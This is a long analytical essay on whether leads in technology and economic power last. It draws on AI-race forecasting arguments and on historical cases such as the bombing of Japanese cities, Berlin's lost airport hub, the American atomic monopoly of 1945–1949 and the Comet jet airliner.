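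He did test deliberate resistance by the follower. He took the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and had the follower try to restrict the leader's technology, computing hardware and investment. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 11.5 percent of cases with it. The same fivefold lead can thus be open to challenge or close to secure, depending on whether AI is improving itself.

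### Pulling ahead without a sudden breakthrough

Sytsma cites an argument by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. Many sceptics expect gradual progress to prevent this, because rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo argues that the leading project can use everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it doesn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.

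Suppose the world publishes 100 useful discoveries a year. The leading project makes another ten in secret, and its closest rival makes nine. The secret discoveries are a small part of the total, but the leader's lead over its rival grows by one discovery every year. If research also becomes much faster while leaks and spying do not, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in technology.

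Critics objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so falls behind rivals that reinvest their profits. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a government could support such a project for several years. A company can also sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works. Kokotajlo later found a big mistake in his original argument, although a reviewer thought its central claim survived.

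Secrecy would make such a lead especially vulnerable to leaks, since a leak could give the rival years of discoveries at once. If the chance of a serious leak is 20 percent each year, the project has only a 33 percent chance of avoiding one for five years. Its lead might grow steadily over that time without becoming any more secure.

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world emphasises economic size instead. In Sytsma's summary, Davidson argues that a country could become dominant simply by growing faster than everyone else. If a country produced a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30 percent a year while other countries grew by 5 percent, it would produce half of the world's output after about five years and nine-tenths after about fifteen.

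A disaster that destroyed a tenth of the country's output would delay these dates by only about six months if growth rates stayed the same. An event that let its technology spread could do more damage, because it would raise growth elsewhere. If other countries also began to grow by 30 percent, the leader's share would stop rising. Davidson's argument therefore implies that the leader is more vulnerable to leaks, defections or political decisions that change growth rates than to temporary losses.

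### Using a short lead to obtain a longer one

A leader does not need to wait for economic feedback if it can reach lock-in escape velocity, where each period of security helps it obtain a longer one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a group might at first secure only its hold on power, and later use that power to fix particular laws or values. He thinks this could happen gradually, without anyone having planned it from the start.

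The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the means to make a position permanent. Suppose a government has a 40 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, 20 percent in the next twenty, 10 percent in the following forty, and so on, with each period twice as long and half as risky as the one before. It would have about a 39 percent chance of never losing power. Among governments with these odds, about two-thirds of those that lost power would lose it in the first ten years, while accidents could still remove them.

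MacAskill also describes how a leader could use the same process to slow down. The country ahead in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed more time, and extend the pause. He thinks it could pause for the first month without losing its lead. Unless rivals paused too, each extension would give them longer to catch up and leave the leader with less protection against an accident when it resumed work.

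## What happened after sudden shocks to leading industries and places

The views that accidents, catch-up or self-reinforcement decide who stays ahead differ on whether sudden shocks have lasting effects, whether the best-known reversals in the history of technology were accidents, and which forces act on leads in AI. Economists have good evidence on the first question. Wars and governments have sometimes hit certain cities, industries or laboratories and spared others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. These events are natural experiments because researchers can compare the ones that were hit with the ones that were spared, much as Jones and Olken used the deaths of national leaders.

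Suppose an accident cuts a leader's lead by 100 points. If only luck changes the lead after that, it will still be 100 points smaller ten years later, on average, than it would have been without the accident. If rivals close 20 percent of the gap each year by copying the leader, the difference shrinks to about 11 points over the same period. If the lead grows by 10 percent a year, the difference grows to about 260 points.

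If the damage from a shock fades, that is evidence of some regular force that pulls the ranking back. Lasting damage could come from luck alone or from self-reinforcement, and a second shock in the opposite direction helps to tell the two apart. The second shock cancels the first if only luck is at work, but the old leader doesn't return if a rival has locked in its position in the meantime.

### Cities and laboratories that lost their buildings

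American bombers destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. About 300,000 people died. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein published a study of whether the bombing changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) calls the study seminal. It followed 303 cities, about 80 percent of which had suffered almost no damage. Which cities were bombed depended partly on luck. For example, an American crew bombed Nagasaki only because cloud hid the primary target, Kokura.

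Davis and Weinstein assumed that each city has a normal share of the national population and that a fraction ρ of any departure from it survives into the next period. If ρ is 1, city sizes follow a random walk and the damage is permanent. If ρ is 0, the city recovers completely. Setting other influences aside,

change in log share after the war = (ρ − 1) × change in log share caused by the bombing.

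A coefficient of −1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they predicted each city's wartime growth from its deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

For 1947 to 1960 the coefficient was −1.05, so the typical city had fully recovered. Adjusted for each city's growth rate before the war, it was −0.76, so about a quarter of the damage remained in 1960. At a steady rate of recovery, the damage would have halved about every six years. By 1965 the coefficient was −1.03, although given the margin of error, more than a quarter of the damage could have remained. Either way, the result clearly rejects a random walk, in which the damage would have been permanent.

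Hiroshima returned to its pre-war growth trend, though more slowly than most cities. Refugees simply going home, whether or not the location was a good one, does not explain this recovery. The bomb immediately killed about 21 percent of the population, many Japanese feared radiation, and other cities of similar size were close enough to take Hiroshima's place. Government money also explains little of the recovery in the four worst-hit cities. Reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of their growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by at least 55 percent.

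*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) extended the test to Japanese manufacturing, and Redding and colleagues report that particular industries also returned quickly to their pre-war locations.

The probable reason is that bombs do not destroy what makes a place attractive, such as a harbour, a river or a wide plain. The Japanese regions that were most crowded in 1600 were largely still the most crowded in 1998. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.83, even though in the intervening years the population grew roughly tenfold and the country closed itself to foreign trade and then reopened.

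Redding and colleagues doubt that bombing is a demanding test. Roads and some buildings survived, and owners kept their rights to the land, so people had reasons to rebuild in the same places. Studies of West Germany and Vietnam also found rapid recovery, but Bosker and colleagues found some permanent change in the relative sizes of West German cities.

A more important limitation for leads is that Tokyo lost about the same share of its built-up area as the median bombed city (50.8 and 50.9 percent). A shock changes a lead only if it hurts the leader more than its rivals, so the bombing tested the ranking among these cities much less than the scale of the destruction suggests.

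Scientific output also recovered from bombing. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) measured how the Allied bombing of university buildings affected research in Germany. When a department lost a tenth of its physical capital, its output fell by 0.05 standard deviations, but the effect did not last.

### When a government drove out its scientists

Waldinger compared the bombing with an earlier shock. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. Output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in departments that lost a tenth of their scientists, four times as much as in those that lost a tenth of their buildings, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others.

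These effects are modest for a single department. If output follows a normal distribution, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to the 42nd percentile after losing a tenth of its scientists, and to the 48th after losing a tenth of its buildings. But small effects can determine which of two close rivals leads. Suppose a department is 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its nearest rival and output falls in proportion to the loss. Losing 15 percent of its scientists would eliminate that lead, while losing 15 percent of its buildings would temporarily reduce it by a quarter.

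Hiroshima lost a larger share of its people and still recovered, so whether a shock is permanent also depends on how easily the people lost can be replaced. Newcomers could fill most jobs in a growing city, but few people could do the work of a leading physicist. Leading scientists may also attract and train the next generation, so losing them may weaken a department long after they would have retired.

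Many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad. When a laboratory loses an important scientist to its rival, the rival gains what the laboratory loses, so the gap between them may change by twice as much as it would if the scientist had died. Waldinger measured the damage to German research but not the benefit to other countries, so his figures leave out part of the effect on Germany's lead.

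His comparison of departments cannot measure the decline of German science as a whole, because defeat and the division of the country affected every department. It also covers a period when research needed less equipment. Rebuilding a particle accelerator takes much longer than refitting a chemistry bench, so the effects of physical damage might last longer today.

The war in Ukraine may provide a modern test of the German pattern. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10 percent after the Russian invasion, and that 22 percent of top universities suffered physical destruction. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If that pattern holds, Ukraine will find it easier to replace the buildings than those scientists, unless they return.

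### An airport hub that did not move back

Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe in 1937. It handled 30.8 percent of German air passengers, while Frankfurt handled 9.5 percent. By 1988, Berlin handled 8.4 percent of West German passengers and Frankfurt 36.5 percent.

The division of Germany caused the reversal. It left West Berlin about 200 kilometres inside East Germany, with only a few permitted air corridors. West Berlin had 60 percent of the whole city's pre-war population and had lost the surrounding region that had supplied passengers. Reunification in 1990 removed most of these handicaps, but Berlin's share was still falling slightly by 2002. Redding and colleagues compared the trends at the two airports before and after each event. They found that division had a large and statistically significant effect and that reunification had an effect close to zero.

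They explain this with a model in which an airline spends a lot to create a hub (an airport where passengers change planes) and cannot recover the money if it later moves the hub. Suppose a hub is worth 10 in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and building a new one costs 4. The table shows why a temporary shock could have a permanent effect.

| Period | Value in Berlin | Value in Frankfurt | Gain from moving | Result |
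|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | 10 | 9 | −1 to Frankfurt | Hub stays in Berlin |
| During division | 4 | 9 | 5 to Frankfurt | Hub moves to Frankfurt |
| After reunification | 10 | 9 | 1 to Berlin | Hub stays in Frankfurt |

The same moving cost helps keep the hub in whichever city has it. If division had reduced Berlin's value only to 6, moving would have gained 3 and cost 4, so the hub would have stayed. High moving costs therefore prevent most shocks from relocating a hub, but they also make the effects of a very large shock hard to reverse. The argument holds even if Berlin recovers only partly. At a value of 8, for instance, it would still have been a reasonable place for a hub if the airline had already built one there.

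All this assumes that Berlin had become a suitable location again, and Redding and colleagues give several reasons to think it had. In each of the 15 other European countries they examined, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it was in the largest city. Germany's largest city is Berlin. About 5.1 million passengers a year began their journeys within 50 kilometres of Berlin's airports, compared with 4.6 million for Frankfurt. Frankfurt was much busier overall because passengers changing planes accounted for 49 percent of its departures.

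They also estimated the value of moving the hub. Even on a generous assumption about airport profits, a change of 2.5 million passengers a year would have a present value of about €0.86 billion. Berlin's planned new terminal was expected to cost around €2 billion, and it would have been at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. Their calculation ignores many ways airlines and passengers might respond to a move, but the cost exceeds the estimated value by enough that even a considerable error would not change the conclusion.

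Their data end only 12 years after reunification. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2018) later reported that Berlin's two airports had reached 33 million passengers by 2016. Low-cost airlines drove much of this growth, and they mostly carry people directly between two cities, so Berlin's air traffic could grow quickly without the city regaining its role as a hub.

The division of Germany explains why Berlin lost the air hub, but not why Frankfurt gained it. Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about a tenth of the traffic. Redding and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that in 1948 the American military chose Frankfurt as the European terminal for its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main base for the Berlin airlift, which supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade, and gained a second runway. A military decision may have determined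 which of several similar cities became the hub, as early downloads determined which of several similar songs succeeded in the Music Lab experiments. A decision of the same size in 1937 would probably not have displaced Berlin.

This case fits the reinforcement view better than the two alternatives. If only luck mattered, reunification should have undone much of the damage. If leads generally eroded, Frankfurt's share would have fallen by the 1980s, but it was stable then at 35 to 40 percent.

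### Shipyards that kept their lead after its cause had gone

Britain's lead in metal shipbuilding also outlasted the conditions that created it. North America dominated wooden shipbuilding in the mid-nineteenth century, but the industry shifted to Britain when builders began to use metal, which was cheaper there. According to Hanlon's (2020) study of the years 1850 to 1911, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, this price advantage had largely disappeared after 1890, but Britain continued to dominate the industry.

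To check whether Britain stayed ahead because of something else about the country, such as its demand for ships, Hanlon compared shipbuilders within North America. He found that American builders on the Atlantic coast, who faced British competition, struggled to move from wood to metal. This suggests that Britain's existing lead held them back, since yards that lost orders to British ones had less chance to gain experience.

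A shortage of skilled labour was one obstacle for followers. In *Skilled Immigrants and American Industrialization*, Hanlon (2018) used census records to study Newport News Shipbuilding, an important American yard that opened in the late nineteenth century. Too few Americans could build large metal ships, and skilled immigrants, mainly from Britain, were important in the yard's early years. A follower could buy metal at the same price as the leader and still lack people who knew how to use it. But if workers can move, followers can hire some of the leader's experienced workers, which limits how secure such a lead can be.

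Chance had little to do with how Britain's lead began. Cheap metal was an ordinary economic advantage, and metal ships turned an established lead in wooden ships into a disadvantage, much as in the leapfrogging model. Britain's lead is still useful evidence because it persisted after its original cause had gone. If a temporary advantage can produce a lasting lead, a lucky advantage of similar size and duration could do the same.

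### When followers gained the right to copy

Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, passed during the First World War, American firms gained licences to use inventions that German companies had patented in the United States. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used these licences to test whether access to a leader's technology helps a follower invent, in a field where Germany had been far ahead since overtaking Britain in dyes.

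Moser and Voena used nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare areas of chemistry that the licensing affected with areas that it did not. Comparing American invention before and after the war would have shown little about the effect of licensing, because demand, tariffs and scientific knowledge were also changing. They found that licensing increased American invention by 20 percent, assuming that the affected and unaffected areas would otherwise have followed similar trends.

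This supports the claim that copying helps a follower do its own research as well as produce what the leader has already invented. The shock therefore changed the rate at which the lead tended to grow or shrink. Suppose Americans had been making 50 inventions a year in some field and Germans 100. A 20 percent increase would raise the American figure to 60. The Germans' total lead would still grow, but by 40 inventions a year instead of 50.

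German inventors also responded. Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied German patents and found that licensing was associated with 28 percent more invention in Germany. If that increase applied to the example, German output would rise to 128 and the yearly difference would widen to 68. The two percentages come from separate comparisons within each country, so their difference doesn't measure the change in the gap. But they show that helping a follower need not reduce what the leader invents, perhaps because competition gave German firms more reason to look for new products.

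The licensed fields were not a random selection either. Baten and colleagues report that wartime demand led to licensing in fields where German invention would otherwise have been weaker, so their estimate may be too low.

### What separates lasting shocks from temporary ones

The table compares the cases from the position of the country, city or industry that was ahead before the shock.

| Former leader | What it lost | Size of the shock or its effect | Did it recover? |
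|---|---|---|---|
| Large Japanese cities | Buildings and residents | Almost half of the buildings in 66 cities | Yes, in about 20 years |
| German science departments, after bombing | Buildings | Output down 0.05 standard deviations for each tenth lost | Yes |
| German science departments, after dismissals | Scientists | Output down 0.2 standard deviations for each tenth lost | No |
| Berlin's airport | Passengers and access to routes | More than 40 years of isolation | Not by 2002 |
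| North American shipbuilders | The advantage of working in wood | Cheaper metal in Britain until about 1890 | Not by 1911 |
| German chemical firms | Control of their American patents | American invention up 20 percent | Unclear |

What a leader lost predicts whether it recovered better than how much was destroyed. Japanese cities suffered by far the worst damage and recovered, while Berlin's airport survived the war but lost its position afterwards. Builders can replace offices and factories from plans, but specialists take years to train, and some of their knowledge exists nowhere else.

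The length of the disruption probably matters as well, because people decide whether to move based on how long they expect it to last. If moving a hub costs €6 billion and keeping it in an isolated city loses €500 million a year, then, ignoring interest, the move pays only if the isolation will last more than 12 years. Once the war ended, nobody in Japan had reason to expect more bombing. In West Germany, fewer than 10 percent of people polled in the 1980s expected to live to see reunification.

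A long disruption also gives rivals time to invest. Frankfurt already had its runways, terminals and connecting flights by the time Berlin was accessible again, and British shipyards had trained a generation of metalworkers before American metal became cheap. Hiroshima rebuilt within a few years, and no other city took over its role in the same way during that time.

One Japanese city is an exception that supports this explanation. A requisition forced businesses out of its central district. Unlike businesses in other cities, they did not return after the requisition ended. A rival centre has developed elsewhere in the city since the 1960s, and the old one has never regained its pre-war position. The city still had the same harbour and hinterland. Businesses may have stayed in the new centre because other businesses were already there.

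The cases are too few to show clearly which of these conditions matters most. Rivals also invested heavily during the long disruptions, and German science lost its specialists for good. Waldinger's comparison is the cleanest because it covers the same universities in the same country, so the difference between losing people and losing buildings is better established than the effect of a disruption's length. The cases also do not show how often shocks have lasting effects, since Redding and colleagues, for example, chose airports partly because the high cost of creating a hub made a permanent change likely.

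### How closely places and industries resemble a technological lead

A leading laboratory would probably recover less well from a shock than the Japanese cities did. A city has natural advantages that no accident can remove, but a laboratory's lead may depend almost entirely on its staff, equipment and unpublished knowledge. The leading firms in the Japanese industries Sutton studied showed no sign of returning to their old positions as reliably as the cities did.

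An airport hub is a closer model if the leading technology needs expensive facilities and becomes more useful as more people adopt it. But unlike an airport, which cannot copy Frankfurt's passenger traffic, a laboratory can copy many of its rival's methods. Copying would make it easier for a former leader to regain the lead and for other rivals to keep up with the new leader.

Most of these shocks were also far larger than the accidents that usually affect a technological race. A laboratory fire is more like the bombing of a university building, from which German departments recovered, than the division of a country. The departure of a few key researchers resembles the dismissals on a smaller scale, and may be the ordinary accident most likely to do lasting damage.

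A leader can recover from a shock and still be too late. Suppose a shock sets a leader back by one and a half times its lead, so that the rival moves ahead by half of the original gap. If the damage then halves every six years, as it did in Japan, the old leader regains first place after about three and a half years. Twenty years later, the ranking would show almost no trace of the shock. But if a technology allowed whoever was in front to secure its position within three years, the rival would have done so before the old leader caught up.

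## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan three weeks later. No other country had such a weapon until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. For just over four years, the United States had a monopoly on the most destructive weapon ever made, while its main rival was recovering from a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people.

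The Soviet test ended the American monopoly and eroded the American lead, but it did not put the Soviet Union ahead. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the Soviet arsenal was perhaps a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s.

### How long people expected the monopoly to last

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American programme to build the bomb), gave three forecasts in three months of how long another country would need to build its own. In September 1945 he thought the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. In *How Long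 Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin compares these figures with other forecasts, some of which appear in the table.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
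| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them, but Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and thought the hard part was building the factories. Industrialists encouraged this view. According to War on the Rocks, one testified that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium that can explode from the rest. In June 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade of Japan's surrender even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints. But a bomb can also use plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and it was tested two years before the Soviets had any highly enriched uranium.

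Groves was also more confident because he knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. This was the nearest the United States came to securing its lead, because a rival without uranium could not build a bomb however good its scientists were. The plan failed because uranium is fairly common. Few people had looked for it before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment.

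The shorter forecasts were closer, but not always for good reasons. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the US Air Force with getting the date right. Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, had an interest in predicting an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy had an interest in predicting a late one. He also notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The United States had no agents on Soviet territory to correct them. According to an early intelligence estimate, which the CIA has since published, a forecast ten years ahead could rest only on projection and "reasonable conjecture".

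### Priority and published science

In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies obtained a summary of the MAUD report, a British study which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it for months. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. A small research project began in late 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it, but Holloway calculates that it still had only about a thousand people in early 1945. According to a Carnegie Corporation account of his book (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test their bomb.

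Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them in mining and construction. The first Soviet test came four years after the decree, compared with three and a half years for the Manhattan Project. Gordin thinks nearly every forecaster failed to anticipate this effort. They had judged what a ruined economy could do in normal circumstances, but Stalin was willing to divert resources from an impoverished population and take factories from Eastern Europe.

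Comparing Britain with the Soviet Union helps separate the effect of priority from that of knowledge. British physicists had worked on the American bombs, so Britain already knew much of what Soviet spies were stealing. Yet it did not test its own bomb until 1952 (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Britain's economy was smaller, so the comparison is rough, but knowing how to build a bomb was clearly not enough to produce one quickly.

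Published science was still essential. German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in December 1938 and announced it soon afterward. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of explosive material. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. It is hard to say how many years these publications saved, because no country attempted a bomb without the published physics. The most useful information may have been the news from Hiroshima, which proved that the weapon worked.

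### What the spies contributed

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Ord. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two, mainly because spies told Moscow in March 1943 that a reactor could produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. Rhodes thinks the Soviets would otherwise have learned this only in August 1945. Holloway agrees that espionage sped up the project but gives no figure in the interview. He stresses that the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists who could use what the spies sent.

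The spies also supplied the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and Kurchatov and Khariton copied it to save time. Copying it may have brought the test forward by less than it seems. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, but the reactor that made the plutonium started up only in June 1948 and, according to an Atomic Heritage Foundation history, did not work satisfactorily until that autumn. If the physicists had needed an extra year to design a bomb themselves, they could have done that work while they waited for the plutonium.

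The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of what Soviet scientists could do without a design to copy. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one based on the same principle in November 1955. Shortly before the Soviet test, the project's leaders wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet scientists had found it themselves. By then, however, they had years of experience, and American tests had shown that very large explosions were possible. Still, a three-year delay on a more difficult weapon suggests that a lack of blueprints would have postponed the first Soviet atomic bomb rather than prevented it.

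### Uranium in a leather factory

In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany to look for more. In Berlin a bookkeeper happened to direct them to a building where researchers had experimented with uranium. Records there showed that a company had shipped several hundred tons of it, and the manager confessed under interrogation that it was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone of occupation had ten towns with that name. The physicists searched nine without success before finding more than 100 tons in barrels at a leather factory in the tenth. Other searchers found nearly 100 tons at a plant north of Berlin, and in all the Soviets took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany.

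Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the uranium find had saved a year. Oleynikov concludes that German resources, including equipment and scientists as well as uranium, saved up to five years. Five years seems too long for the uranium alone, because in 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany.

The Americans were also lucky in Germany. At the end of the war their troops entered an area due to become part of the Soviet zone and removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide before they left. If they had missed it, the Soviets might have had four times as much German uranium.

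### Whether the monopoly could have survived

The time saved by espionage and the time saved by captured uranium cannot simply be added together, because physicists could work on the design while others looked for uranium. Without either advantage, the Soviet test would probably have come between 1950 and 1952, or in 1954 or later using Oleynikov's highest figure. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had all predicted 1951, and according to Gordin none of the forecasters explicitly accounted for espionage. The 1951 prediction may therefore have been about right for a Soviet Union without spies, though partly by coincidence, since the forecasters also underestimated Stalin's effort.

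To show that an accident ended the monopoly, a historian has to imagine a small change, rule out other causes that would have had the same effect, and estimate how long the monopoly would otherwise have lasted. One such change would be if the Soviets had not found the barrels in Neustadt. The first Soviet reactor needed 46 tons of uranium, and the second, which made the plutonium, needed 150. Without the 100 tons from Neustadt, the remaining German compounds would have yielded about 170 tons of metal. That would have filled the first reactor and about four-fifths of the second, and the engineers would have had to wait for ore from the mines to fill the rest. The delay might have been months rather than years.

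It is also easy to imagine Fuchs never going to Los Alamos, but David Greenglass, a machinist there, and Theodore Hall, a physicist, also gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. Removing all the spies would be a much larger change. Ord attributes their recruitment largely to the appeal of communism in the 1930s, when Cambridge University alone may have had about 150 members of communist cells. Keeping the Soviets away from the Erzgebirge would have required a different end to the war.

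The accident view therefore explains the date of the Soviet test better than it explains why there was a test at all. Different luck could easily have extended the monopoly from four years to six, but is much less likely to have extended it to fifteen. Britain, an American ally, would have ended the monopoly in the strict sense in 1952 anyway.

The catch-up view fits the longer period well. The Soviet Union was a large state with excellent physicists, and it knew that the bomb worked. The United States could not keep the physics secret or corner the uranium. But catching up depended heavily on a political decision. The Soviet project made little progress while it had low priority, even though the Soviets already had valuable secrets. Stalin raised its priority because the Americans had used the bomb, so the decision was itself a response to the lead.

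### Why a monopoly did not bring control

The American government declassified its early stockpile figures in 1993. The table shows them beside the higher figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy (1993) | Total explosive power, same source (kilotons) | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
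| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The American atomic arsenal was small for most of the monopoly. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people within five months. If all 13 bombs in the 1947 arsenal had reached Soviet cities and each had killed that many, about 1.8 million people would have died, or 7 percent of Soviet deaths in the Second World War. The American air force could not have counted on delivering them all. In early 1948 it had only about thirty bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and these needed foreign bases to attack most Soviet cities and return.

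The monopoly on the bomb was therefore far from a decisive strategic advantage. In a discussion of Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe. The second reader's argument was stronger because the United States had so few bombs.

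Threats did not work well either. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would give him leverage over Moscow. Stalin expected this and decided to show that he would not give way. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway adds that Stalin did not think war was close, because the Americans were tired of fighting and were sending their soldiers home. In 1948, when the United States had 50 bombs and the Soviet Union had none, Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

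The United States also tried to control the bomb by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. No country could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before controls began, and it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. The plan would have stopped the Soviet project while the United States still had bombs, so accepting it would have meant giving up on a Soviet bomb, which was Stalin's highest priority.

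The remaining option was to attack before the Soviets had a bomb. *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, found that arguments for preventive war were surprisingly widespread in the United States between 1945 and 1954. Their logic was that a temporary advantage is worth most if it is used early. But President Truman rejected the idea, which many Americans considered immoral. Forecasts of a long monopoly may also have made a decision seem less urgent. Anyone who believed Groves's forecast to the Senate expected the monopoly to last until at least 1960.

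### What another two years might have changed

If the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in 1951 instead of 1949, the United States would have had a much larger arsenal while it was still the only nuclear power. According to Department of Energy figures, the United States had 438 bombs in 1951, with more than eight times the explosive power of its 1949 stockpile. But some of that growth was a reaction to the Soviet test and to the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme five months after the Soviet test. Without the 1949 test, the Americans might have built up their forces more slowly.

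Even the larger arsenal would probably not have been enough to win a war. Holloway describes a study in which the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov found that the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with the roughly 1,000 fission bombs it had in 1953. The laboratory was assessing its own country's ability to survive, so it may have been too optimistic, but the American arsenal of 1951 was less than half that size.

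Two more years of monopoly could still have affected Soviet behaviour. Oleynikov argues that without the time the Soviet Union gained from Germany, Stalin would have been less aggressive and the Korean War would have gone differently. That is plausible, though he was willing to risk the Berlin blockade without a bomb. It seems less likely that the United States would have used the extra time to secure its lead. It had not tried to do so by force in four years, and the objections to preventive war would still have applied.

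The case is awkward for the reinforcement view. Once the United States had built its reactors and enrichment plants, it could produce bombs much faster, and its arsenal grew from two bombs to 170 in four years. But the larger arsenal did not slow the Soviet reactors. A supporter of the view could answer that the lead would have reinforced itself if the United States had used force to stop the Soviet programme. Stopping it by force, however, would have required far more destructive power than the United States had during the monopoly. According to the Sarov study, the United States could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert by 1957, with about 5,000 weapons, many of them hydrogen bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too.

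## The Comet airliner and the Soviet space programme

Britain put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, but two broke up in the air in 1954, and the American company Boeing later took the market. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966, and the United States reached the Moon first. People often say that both countries would have stayed ahead with better luck. As with the atomic monopoly, the question is whether a small change in events would have kept the leader ahead, and for how long.

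### Britain's lead in jet airliners

De Havilland, a British aircraft company, began designing the Comet in September 1946 and first flew it in July 1949. On 2 May 1952 the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), opened the world's first jet passenger service, from London to Johannesburg. According to BAE Systems' *de Havilland DH.106 Comet 1 and 2*, the Comet cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 86½ hours to 36 and carried more than 30,000 passengers in its first year. Airlines in France, India, Japan and Brazil bought or ordered Comets, and Pan American, the leading American international airline, ordered a larger model, the Comet 3.

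An American magazine wrote at the time that Britain was three to five years ahead in jet airliners. Boeing's prototype jet transport first flew on 15 July 1954, five years after the Comet's first flight, and its 707 entered passenger service six and a half years after the Comet.

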